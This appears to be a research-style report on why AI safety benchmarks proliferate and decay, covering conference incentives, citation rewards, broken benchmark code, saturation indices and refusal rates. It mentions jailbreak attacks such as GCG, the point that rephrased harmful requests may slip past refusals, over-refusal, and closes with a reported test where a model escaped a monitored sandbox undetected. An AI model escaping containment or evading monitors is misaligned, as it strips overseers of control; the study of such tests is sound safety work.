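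Some tests need to be run only once, so a low rate of reuse is not necessarily a failure. The smallest dataset in SafetyPrompts has 40 prompts, which its makers wrote to test how readily models would produce hate speech, as part of a study of whether a small amount of safety training improves a model. Little is lost if no company ever runs those prompts again. A test for one language or profession can also matter a great deal to a few users, even if it is rarely reused because most developers may have no need for it.

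This defence does not work for a benchmark whose purpose is to compare models in general. Its value depends on how many developers run it, and the effect is steeper than one might expect. If k out of n releases include a result on some test, the share of all pairs of releases that the test can compare is:

k(k − 1) / n(n − 1)

BBQ appeared in six of the 29 releases from 2024, so only 15 of the 406 possible pairs of releases, or 3.7 per cent, could be compared on it. TruthfulQA appeared in eight, which raised the share to 6.9 per cent. The share was higher for AIME 2025 in the following year's announcements, but still only about 22 per cent. A test would have had to appear in 21 of the 29 releases from 2024 for half of the pairs to be comparable.

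The limited use of even the leading safety datasets is more worrying than the large number that go unused. In 2024, the most popular one appeared in barely more than a quarter of releases. If developers ran ten of 144 safety datasets on every important model and left the rest to specialists, users would be well served, even though a smaller share of datasets would be in use than in 2024.

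## How do conferences and their deadlines favour new benchmarks?

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which generally give them more credit for making a benchmark than for maintaining one. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). These submissions cover all of machine learning, and the share that concerns safety is unknown.

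### What an author must produce

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) asked for a paper, a copy of any new dataset on a public hosting site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and a file describing the data in a standard format. Benchmark suites also had to include working code. Authors can finish all of this by the deadline. New datasets are supposed to remain available long-term, but they can stay online for years without anyone correcting errors or using them to test a new model.

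Some benchmarks take even less extra work because they begin as part of another project. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used test of whether a model can tell praise from criticism, which first appeared in a paper about a new method. In AI safety, six of the entries in SafetyPrompts come from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a paper about how to train models. The researchers needed test prompts anyway, and releasing them took little extra work.

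Dehghani and colleagues also describe a self-serving reason to build a test. In a field without established benchmarks, researchers can choose or design one that suits their own model. Their examples come from recommender systems and game-playing programs, so they don't show how common this is in safety research. But a team with a new defence against jailbreaks has the same opportunity if it also writes the attacks used to test it.

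### What reviewers reward

NeurIPS (2026) asked reviewers for the 2026 track to judge papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under its guidelines, a benchmark can be significant because it fills "a meaningful gap" or makes comparisons more reliable. Reviewers should also consider whether another team could run the benchmark from the paper and whether others are likely to use the work. They have to guess when a benchmark is new, because normally nobody outside the team that built it has had a chance to run it.

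Authors choose from eight kinds of contribution. One covers replications and audits of earlier evaluations, but none covers maintenance. A team that has spent a year correcting labels and repairing code would have to present the work as something else, perhaps a redesign or an audit, and find a new insight to report.

NeurIPS reports that 84 per cent of the papers that its Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets. This is weak evidence that reviewers prefer such papers, because the track exists largely to publish datasets. If 84 per cent of submissions also introduced one, reviewers showed no preference. Testing for a preference would require separate acceptance rates for papers that introduce datasets and papers that do not.

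The track is about as hard to get into as the main track. In 2024 it accepted 25.3 per cent of submissions, about 460 papers, compared with 25.8 per cent in the main track. The chairs do say that dataset papers have the advantage of being "technically incorrect" less often than methods papers. Reviewers' scores are therefore higher and closer together, which makes it hard to distinguish between papers with the same average. In 2025 the chairs had senior reviewers rank the papers as well as score them.

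Reviewers can also miss problems by not looking at the data. In a survey after the 2025 acceptance decisions, 11 per cent of respondents said they had judged the dataset from the paper alone. Only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers answered, so this is about 17 people, and those who answer surveys may well be more careful than the rest. A reviewer who never opens a safety benchmark's data won't notice that one of its "harmful" requests is for tips on using dating apps.

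Checking the code takes longer still. Reviewers in 2026 had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, for all their assigned papers. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that volunteers often can't spare the time to examine unfamiliar code in detail. They had an AI agent check 100 randomly chosen papers from the main track. Of these, 87 had released code, and the agent found the code behind every traced result for only eight. The benchmark track has stricter rules on code, so its papers may do better.

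### What a career gains

The direct evidence on careers comes from a neighbouring field, software engineering. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), a study of research in that field, finds that publishers, employers and funders all reward novelty. Someone who works on replication or shared tools may get neither a paper at a leading conference nor credit towards promotion. One participant complained that researchers put too much effort into "chasing 'new'" and too little into consolidating what they know. Machine learning has similar conferences, and there is little reason to expect it to be very different.

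A widely adopted benchmark is worth far more to its authors than an ordinary paper, but few can count on their benchmark being adopted. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that a small group of technology firms and elite universities accounts for the largest share of high-impact benchmarks. For a doctoral student elsewhere, an accepted paper is a more realistic goal than a test that OpenAI will run, and the paper can be accepted even if no one adopts the benchmark.

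Repairing somebody else's benchmark is riskier than building a new one. SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, has several corrected or filtered versions. One team improved the descriptions of 45 of its problems and released the result as SWE-bench-Lite-FIX. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) warns that such versions may go largely unused unless the people who run the official leaderboard recognise them, as they did with the Verified version. A repair released under a new name also adds to the number of benchmarks.

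### Where can researchers publish checks of old work?

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, the main outlet devoted to replication in machine learning, began in 2018 as an invitation to reproduce published results. University courses adopted it, and one in Amsterdam built its whole curriculum around it. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. The announcement, *MLRC 2026* (2026), acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward replication studies, because they offer no new model designs, datasets or record scores.

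The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) site lists the 16 papers the track accepted for 2026, which are due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December. Two of them examine the same paper on fairness in recommendations, and two others both examine a paper on interpreting neural networks. One tests web agents on existing benchmarks. Judging by their titles, none replicates a safety benchmark.

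The gap between these 16 papers and the roughly 460 that the benchmark track accepted in 2024 does not show that NeurIPS turns replications away. The site doesn't list the number of submissions, so the 16 could be most of those submitted or a small fraction. Even a submission count would be hard to interpret, because the hardest selection took place when the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* decided which papers to accept, before their own track's committee saw them. The benchmark track also takes replications and audits, so 16 is not the total for the conference.

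The extra step makes this a slower way to get credit. Authors must pass the journal's review and then a second, lighter one, and their papers do not appear in the conference's own proceedings (NeurIPS, 2026). But the journal accepts submissions all year, so a team whose replication runs into trouble need not rush to meet a deadline in May.

*Position* (2025) proposes that conferences add a track for refutations and critiques, on the grounds that flawed papers waste the time of those who build on them and encourage others to exaggerate. NeurIPS (2026) explicitly invited critiques and negative results to its benchmark track, now called Evaluations & Datasets. The change is too recent to have had much effect on the benchmarks counted so far.

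### Deadlines and model releases

Benchmark authors who wait for a conference end up publishing results on old models. Baack and colleagues say that major conferences usually publish papers five to six months after submission. The NeurIPS 2026 deadline was 6 May, authors heard the decision on 24 September, and the conference opens on 6 December, seven months after the deadline.

Developers release many new models while a paper is under review. The 11 companies and institutes that Baack's team followed made 139 releases in 2025, an average of about one every four weeks for each. At that rate, they would release about 54 models between the NeurIPS deadline and the decision, and about 81 by the start of the conference. Many of these would be minor variants, but a table of the latest models from early May would be badly out of date by December.

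Preprints reduce the delay, since authors can put a paper online without waiting for reviewers. Authors can also update the results from May, because the benchmark may still work well on the new models even though its table of scores is out of date. But someone has to pay to run the test again, and by December the authors may be preparing another paper for the next deadline.

Deadlines probably also favour new benchmarks because building one is easier to finish on time than replicating or maintaining one, although nobody seems to have measured this. If time runs short, a team building a benchmark can cut a category of harm or test fewer models, whereas a team replicating one depends on somebody else's code and may discover in the last week that it doesn't run. Maintenance has no natural finishing point at which to submit a paper.

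### Prizes for new benchmarks

Prize money has also gone directly to new safety benchmarks. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety with funding from Schmidt Sciences, opened in March 2024 and offered $250,000 for new benchmarks. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition drew nearly 100 submissions and gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score.

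Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, won one of the three top prizes in a competition for new benchmarks. Anthropic and government AI safety institutes in the US and UK had already used it, so such a competition can reward useful benchmarks. The win also brought publicity. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* described the win as national recognition.

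It is less clear that SafeBench led to many new benchmarks. It drew about 100 entries for $250,000 in prizes, an average of $2,500 per entry, which would not pay for much of a researcher's time. Many teams may have entered work they were going to publish anyway.

Prizes for checking published work have been smaller. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts models and datasets, offered $4,000 in computing credits for the best reproductions of papers from ICML, another large conference. SafeBench had offered more than 60 times as much, in cash. This compares only two competitions, and Hugging Face also gave computing credits to hundreds of participants. More than 1,200 people took part despite the smaller prize.

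### Cheaper prompts, and cheaper replication

Language models have made it much easier to write a benchmark's prompts. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million words, generating a thousand 50-word prompts would cost 50 cents, or $10 if the team generated 20 drafts for every prompt it kept. If a person then spent two minutes checking each of the thousand prompts, that would take 33 hours. A team in a hurry can therefore save far more by skipping the checks than by finding a cheaper model.

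This applies mainly to question-and-answer tests. Rogge (2026) explains in *Evaluating agents on the Hub* that an agent's task can involve a whole software project with several applications running inside it, and that the model may take tens or hundreds of actions. Grading may need a separate environment and another model as judge. Agent benchmarks still grew faster than any other part of the field in 2025, so the ease of producing prompts can't be the main reason for the recent growth. Coding agents may have made these environments easier to build too, but how much easier is unknown.

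Replication is also getting easier. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes the Hugging Face challenge, in which 1,221 people using coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge rated 266 of them fully reproduced and found at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single quick replication is not always sufficient evidence.

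Eleven researchers checked 120 of the problems that Iversen's auditing agent had reported and rated only 10 per cent as wrong or trivial. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model to replicate papers, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back from its training. Agents like these could check whether an old safety benchmark still runs and gives the published scores. Replicating the scores would not show that they measure safety, because even a perfect replication can reproduce a bad judge's mistakes.

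### An invented comparison of cost and reward

This example, which uses **invented numbers**, shows how these incentives might look to a researcher deciding what to do next. A new benchmark paper at a good conference is worth 10 points to their career, and other kinds of recognition are worth less.

| Invented figures | New benchmark | Replication | Year of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of work | 20 | 10 | 10 |
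| Chance of recognition | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| Value of that recognition | 10 points | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected reward | 5 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| **Expected reward per week** | **0.25** | **0.16** | **0.05** |

The new benchmark takes the most work but earns the most points per week. Maintenance reliably brings a little thanks and almost nothing else. A year of it would have to be worth 2.5 points, a quarter of the value of a conference paper, to match the new benchmark.

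The order of the other two is less certain. If the chance of publishing a replication were 70 per cent, it would earn 0.28 points a week, slightly more than the new benchmark. Faster work could have the same effect. If AI tools cut the new benchmark to 12 weeks and the replication to three, the two would earn about 0.42 and 0.53 points a week, and a researcher who cared only about points would choose the replication.

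The table leaves out the value of maintenance to everyone else. If 20 teams use a benchmark and each would otherwise lose a week repairing the code, ten weeks of maintenance save 20 weeks of work, but the savings go to the other teams. The usual remedy is for users to fund the maintenance jointly, but no such arrangement exists. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes shared regional benchmarks, but lists as open questions who should maintain them and who should pay for the computing.

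### Do these incentives cause the growth?

Almost all of this evidence is descriptive. It shows that researchers have good reasons to make new benchmarks, but not how many they would have made if the rewards had been different.

The timing suggests that the NeurIPS track alone doesn't explain the boom in safety benchmarks. The track opened in 2021, but safety benchmarks surged only in 2023, after ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2024, submissions to the track nearly doubled, while neither Solanke's catalogue nor SafetyPrompts gives good evidence that releases of safety benchmarks grew at all. Safety is a small part of the track, so releases need not rise with total submissions, but they should match more closely if conference demand were the main cause.

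New AI systems are a more obvious cause of new benchmarks. A 2021 test in which a model finishes a sentence can't show whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a web page. Researchers would have needed a new test for that under any system of academic promotion. Academic careers also can't explain all the new benchmarks, since about half the people who wrote the 2025 benchmarks that developers highlighted worked in industry. Companies have their own uses for a new benchmark, such as advertising a model's strengths.

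There is better evidence that incentives affect how much care people take over old work. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) studied programs that predict how people will rate films. Five years of papers had reported that new methods beat the old ones on MovieLens 10M, a popular dataset. They reran an old method with proper settings, and its error fell from the published 0.8197 to 0.7633, just below the best result reported for a new method (0.7634). Adding other techniques known for almost a decade lowered the error to 0.7485.

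These old methods had received far more attention in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that ended in 2009. Entrants repeatedly reran and improved simple methods because the prize went to the team with the lowest error, whatever method it used. Rendle and colleagues suggest that researchers neglected this work on MovieLens because good results from an old method are rarely considered worth publishing. The two cases differ in other ways and concern methods rather than benchmarks, but they are the closest comparison here of how people work under different rewards.

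New risks can explain why researchers keep writing new tests, but not why so few repair the old ones. BBQ's questions about social bias, for example, stayed just as relevant when agents arrived. The lack of reward for repair is a more convincing explanation, though nobody has measured how much of the neglect is due to conferences and how much to a shortage of time.

The NeurIPS organisers may already have the data for a better test of whether peer review favours new benchmarks. Authors in the 2026 track had to state what kind of contribution their paper made, so the organisers could compare acceptance rates for new benchmarks and for audits of old ones. If audits were accepted as often but few people submitted them, the obstacle to audits would lie mainly outside the review process, in hiring, funding or the work itself.

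## Do citations reward benchmarks that run and are maintained?

Keeping a safety benchmark's code tidy and up to date doesn't seem to earn it more citations. Working code may help, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. Nearly all of it comes from Chu and colleagues, who tried to run a group of safety benchmarks and compared the results with each benchmark's citation count.

Conferences give very little credit for maintaining benchmarks. If better-maintained benchmarks received more citations, authors would still have a reason to maintain theirs after publishing the paper.

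### Trying to run 31 benchmarks

Chu's team collected 31 benchmarks: 12 on jailbreaks, six on prompt injection and 13 on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. For comparison, they collected 382 non-benchmark papers on the same subjects. They then spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code.

A benchmark passed if its official example script finished. When two testers got different results, the team recorded the better one. These rules made the test lenient, and it didn't check whether the code reproduced the published scores. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the team reports.

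| Result | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Had code that would not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no public code to run | 7 | 23% |

Half of the 24 benchmarks with code ran without changes. At one point the paper states that 61 per cent of the repositories need changes before they can run, but that figure wrongly includes the seven benchmarks without code and the three that never ran.

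Getting a script to finish took about two hours on average. The usual obstacles were mismatched software versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's machine. Only five benchmarks (16 per cent) had a flawless installation guide. Chu's team also surveyed 42 safety researchers. Of these, 32 said they typically spend less than two hours checking whether optional code is usable, so many would presumably give up before the average script ran.

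The team found no improvement in how often the code ran between early 2023 and late 2024, but the sample was too small to show anything but a dramatic change, with only two benchmarks from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024. Installation guides became significantly more common, though this seems to be because one of the two earliest benchmarks lacked one.

### Citations per day

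Chu and colleagues mainly measured adoption by citation density:

citation density = citations by other researchers / days since release

The 31 benchmarks averaged 0.095 citations a day, or about 35 a year. Dividing citations by a paper's age removes most of the advantage that older papers have in a simple count, but not all of it, because other researchers need time to write the papers that cite a new one. Suppose a benchmark gets no citations for 100 days and then one every five days. It averages 0.10 citations a day after 200 days and 0.17 after 600, although the rate of new citations hasn't changed since day 100.

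The sample was also too young to include any benchmark known to be two years old when Chu's team checked, in November 2024, where the papers had been published; 30 of the benchmarks had known dates. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, modelled how citation rates change over time in medicine, psychology, economics and social science. Most of the patterns he found began to affect the rate only about two years after publication. Early citations predict later ones fairly well, but if people drop a benchmark because nobody maintains it, its citations might not reflect that within two years.

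### Famous authors and working code

Citation density was most clearly linked to the prominence of a benchmark's authors. Chu's team measured prominence by the highest h-index among them. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. The rank correlation between this highest h-index and citation density was 0.71, where 1 would mean that both rank the benchmarks identically. Well-known authors may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may make better benchmarks. The study can't separate these explanations.

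Benchmarks with runnable code also had a higher citation density than those without accessible code (p = 0.004), as did the subset whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005). Benchmarks whose code needed changes had no significant advantage over those without accessible code. But these tests don't show that working code draws more citations than broken code. Only three benchmarks had code that wouldn't run, and there was no significant difference between code that ran without changes and code that needed them.

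Causation could also run the other way. A popular benchmark has more users to report bugs, and its authors may fix the code because people are already using it.

Earlier research on machine learning papers in general had similar results. Raff found that papers whose results he could reproduce received more citations, as did papers with public code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites Raff and one other study for such a link, but notes that very few papers have examined incentives for rigour.

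The results depend on the method. A 2021 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy concluded that papers in psychology, economics and social science were cited more when their results did not replicate. Raff reanalysed the data and found no relationship in those three fields. With one simpler model, switching from Google Scholar's citation counts to Semantic Scholar's changed the result.

Chu's team found no significant correlation between citations and code quality. They scored quality with Pylint, a program that checks for errors and poor style, and with an index of how easy the code is to maintain. They also recorded how often and how recently authors changed the code, and how quickly they answered bug reports. None of these measures of upkeep correlated significantly with adoption either.

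This doesn't rule out a moderate reward for maintenance. The team corrected for the number of correlations it tested, which reduces chance findings but makes real ones harder to detect. If the correction covered all 40 pairings of eight code measures with five adoption measures, a correlation in a sample this small would have needed to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant. The correlation with author prominence was strong enough, but a correlation of 0.4 with regular maintenance would probably have been missed.

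In the survey, 20 of the 42 researchers said better code made them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said it made no difference. Thirty-six asked only for code that runs after some debugging, so they had no reason to care about a high Pylint score.

### Benchmarks compared with other papers

Benchmark papers did not clearly draw more citations than the 382 other papers. On average they drew fewer, but a few very popular papers can skew an average, so Chu's team also compared the groups using Cliff's delta. This measure pairs each benchmark paper with each non-benchmark paper, then takes the share of pairs in which the benchmark paper has more citations and subtracts the share in which the non-benchmark paper has more.

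| Measure | Benchmark average minus other papers' average | Cliff's delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per day | −0.019 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.31 |
| Total citations | −17.2 | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| GitHub stars per day | −0.055 | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Total GitHub stars | −54.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

Most researchers publish their code on GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The typical benchmark had more stars than the typical paper of another kind, but the evidence that benchmarks are also cited more is too weak to rely on. Making a benchmark seems to attract attention from people who use code, which citations only partly measure.

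Benchmark authors also appeared to maintain their code better than other authors did. They were more likely to have a public repository (an online folder for a project's code and data), updated it about twice as often over its lifetime, and answered bug reports about 250 hours sooner on average.

These averages need some caution because the count of changes includes work done while the authors were still building the benchmark, and the gap in response times varied widely by subject. For hallucination, benchmark authors replied over 1,000 hours sooner than the others, but for prompt injection they took about 750 hours longer. Still, people who make safety benchmarks do, if anything, more maintenance than their colleagues, without any clear reward in citations.

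### How a software update can split a benchmark

Even a carefully written benchmark can stop working when the software it depends on changes. Many benchmarks send prompts to OpenAI's models through a library of ready-made code that the company provides. Authors can pin the library to an exact version or let each user install the newest one.

According to Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x*, anyone who installed the library without naming a version from 6 November 2023 onward got version 1.x, in which many commands had new names. For example, `openai.ChatCompletion.create()` became `client.chat.completions.create()`. Benchmark code that used the old name no longer worked with the new library.

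Chu's team found that 21 of 27 benchmark repositories used this library, and six of the 21 had problems with it. Four used the old commands without pinning a version. Two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library could run all their code.

One of the team's two testers rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's migration guide, while the other added code to translate between the versions or altered the library itself. For the four benchmarks that used only old commands, they could instead have reinstalled the earlier version.

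Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the two repairs gave different scores. The scores may have been the same if both repairs sent the same prompts with the same settings. But a change of version can unintentionally affect a score. According to Microsoft, version 1.x automatically retries after an error. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests fail the first time and the benchmark counts a missing answer as safe. If the model answers 40 per cent of the prompts harmfully, a team using the old version would measure an attack success rate of about 36 per cent. A team using the new version would measure about 40 per cent if the retries succeeded.

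Other small choices can affect results more. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. On one small Llama model, its success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent across several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as the template around the prompt and the numerical precision of the model. The rate fell to 47 per cent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Someone repairing old code could easily change one of these settings without recording it, though a library update would not necessarily change any of them.

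OpenAI has since made the Responses API the main interface to its models. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some models behaved quite differently through the new interface. The researchers suspected that this affected only fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, but they hadn't checked. OpenAI promises to support the previous interface indefinitely, so benchmark authors don't have to switch, but those who do should check that the scores stay the same.

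Shared software could spare each team from making its own repairs. Beyer and colleagues say that many researchers still write their own code because the shared packages can be unreliable, inflexible and hard to learn. Researchers also can't be sure that anyone will maintain a package they adopt, and Beyer's team thinks academia gives too little recognition to people who maintain packages. They base this on experience rather than measurement, but it is consistent with Chu's data, which show no clear reward for upkeep.

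### Does a finished dataset need updates?

Solanke reports that 137 of 195 safety benchmarks (70 per cent) have stale GitHub repositories and 96 (49 per cent) have stale datasets on Hugging Face. The paper never defines "stale", which could mean unchanged for six months or for two years. A short cutoff would include almost any benchmark whose authors stopped work on it at publication. The percentages may also understate the problem, since some of the 195 may have no repository or dataset at all.

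A list of prompts can remain useful for years without changes, and it has to stay the same if people want to compare a 2026 model with one from 2023. If maintainers need to correct errors, they should release the corrected list as a new version. Code needs more attention because the software it depends on keeps changing. But old code with pinned dependency versions may still run, so trying it is a better test than checking the date of its last change.

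The three Chinese benchmarks that the newsletter ChinAI followed up on show that an update can mean different things. One of them, Flames, tests whether models share human values. Its GitHub page last changed in December 2023, a month after the benchmark's release, and its public leaderboard still showed results from that time. ChinAI points out that developers can sometimes run such a benchmark themselves, so an old leaderboard doesn't mean that the test is unusable.

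By contrast, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, published new results for its benchmark every quarter. But the first round, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power, while the results for early 2025 covered only hallucination. Readers therefore couldn't use the benchmark to tell whether models had become less power-seeking over that year, even though it was the best maintained of the three.

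### What AdvBench's citations count

Solanke notes that AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, although its paper is still a preprint. The 31 benchmarks in Chu's study together had about 950 citations when the team collected its data. A benchmark evidently doesn't need to be published at a conference to become well known. Chu's team also found no significant link between publication status and citation density, though the result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.072).

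Many of those 2,600 citations may have little to do with the benchmark. The paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced GCG, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between them. Beyer and colleagues cite the paper for both. They also criticise AdvBench for its repetitive prompts and for questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. A citation index would count this as one citation, just as it would for a paper that ran the full benchmark.

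Some researchers do run AdvBench. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six kinds of jailbreak to each of its 520 requests, which gives 3,120 prompts. Other teams use only part of a dataset. Beyer's team found safety studies that used as few as 40 prompts, often without properly explaining how they chose them.

A paper can also cite a benchmark just to quote its scores. Raff found that machine learning papers with more tables drew more citations, and suggested this might be because tables make results easier for others to reuse. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers that cite AdvBench ran it.

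Heavy use also does not show that a test is valid. *Intent Laundering* (2026) analysed the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and found that many, such as "commit identity theft", state the harmful purpose openly. The paper argues that even unskilled criminals rarely write like this. If that is right, a model could score well by recognising suspicious words and still help a criminal who phrased the request more carefully.

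## How quickly do saturation and contamination wear a benchmark out?

Some benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, but most of the evidence concerns tests of ability rather than safety. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 popular language model benchmarks and found 29 saturated, including 43 per cent of those released in the previous two years. Researchers usually count only two of the 60, AIR-Bench and TruthfulQA, as safety benchmarks.

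A safety test can also lose its value well before models reach its ceiling. A model may have trained on the prompts, or it may recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in real use.

### How the saturation index works

Akhtar's team compared the best model's score on each benchmark with the fifth-best model's. If the gap is small relative to the random error in the scores, the ranking of the top models means little.

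The random error depends on the number of items, n. When a model gets a share s of the items right, the variance of its score is about s(1 − s)/n, and the variance of the gap between two models is the sum of their variances. The team made one change to this textbook formula, which was to replace n with a smaller "effective" number of items:

- n_eff = n^a, with a = 0.5
- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]
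- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, R is the gap measured in standard errors, and S is the saturation index. S is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The 29 saturated benchmarks are those with an S of at least 0.7, meaning the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

Take an invented test with 400 items, on which the best model scores 0.98 and the fifth-best 0.95. The result depends heavily on a:

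| a | Effective items | SE | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.12 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (the study's choice) | 20 | 0.058 | 0.52 | 0.76 | High |
| 1 (the textbook formula) | 400 | 0.013 | 2.32 | 0.005 | Very low |

This test is saturated with a = 0.5, but with a = 1 the gap between the models is more than two standard errors, which most researchers would accept as a real difference.

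The team chose 0.5 as a compromise because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would hardly ever count as saturated under the textbook formula. But the choice greatly affects how many benchmarks count as saturated. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 raises S to the power √n, so a 400-item test would need an S of at least 0.98 under the study's setting to remain saturated under the textbook setting. The S of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, would drop from 0.92 to 0.14.

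The study's own sensitivity check also found that the categories depend heavily on the parameter *a*. Only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category when *a* rose to 1, and 23.3 per cent (14 of 60) when it fell to 0. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the "nearly half" figure is much less reliable.

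The study's scores come from 2025 models, and newer models have probably saturated more of the 60 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have also been updated. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work in a computer's command line, came out in April 2025. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task from version 4.0 in November 2026.

### A tie at the top can have several causes

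Akhtar's team uses the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score, so the index measures only whether the best models are tied, not whether they are near the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79 per cent, which is stagnation rather than saturation by the team's own definition.

MATH-500 is closer to saturation. GPT-2 scored 6.9 per cent on these problems in 2021, while the top five models in the study scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. The team also found evidence of contamination, so part of the improvement may come from models having been trained on the problems.

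The team also tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark saturate faster:

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More often saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests not written by people | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written tests lasted better at similar ages; synthetic ones were too new to judge |
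| Tests with fixed answer choices | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | Slightly more saturation with age; no significant link to citations after allowing for age |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

Four private tests are too few to support the boldest conclusion drawn from the first result, that keeping a test private does little to prevent saturation. If private tests saturated as often as the rest, there would still be a 7 per cent chance that none of the four was saturated. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence that privacy doesn't help, since even finding all four unsaturated would have been weak evidence that it does.

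Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5 per cent were saturated, compared with 42.9 per cent of those under two years old. In an analysis of all the properties together, however, age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly results from how the index is calculated, since more items mean a smaller standard error for the same gap.

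These findings don't show how long a benchmark typically lasts. The study covers a single point in time, and a new benchmark can have a high index from its first day if the leading models happen to score alike. The sample also favours benchmarks that stayed in use. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, which leaves out tests that developers tried once and dropped.

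### Why a near-perfect refusal rate need not mean safety

A model that gets every item right on a good arithmetic test can probably do arithmetic, but one that refuses every harmful prompt in a safety test may still be unsafe, partly because many of these tests are small. If a model refuses all 100 prompts in a set, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 3 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 30,000 harmful answers.

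A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same prompt, because it can comply the next time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) therefore estimates a separate probability of refusal for each prompt. The method starts from the assumption that a model will refuse a given prompt either nearly always or almost never, and updates the estimate after each answer. From that starting point, the estimated probability of refusal is 75 per cent after one refusal and about 95 per cent after ten in a row.

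A model can also get a perfect score by refusing too much. *TERM* (2026), which tests a defence against jailbreaks, checks for this with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Two models that refuse every harmful request may differ widely in how many of these harmless prompts they refuse, so a pair of tests can remain useful after one has saturated.

When researchers test what an agent can do, refusals can hide the behaviour they want to measure. OpenAI lists this among the effects that can undermine an evaluation. A recent example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions.

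According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of the runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. If the same refusal rate held in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The 45 per cent figure is more relevant to someone worried about a jailbroken copy of the model. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the model that customers use.

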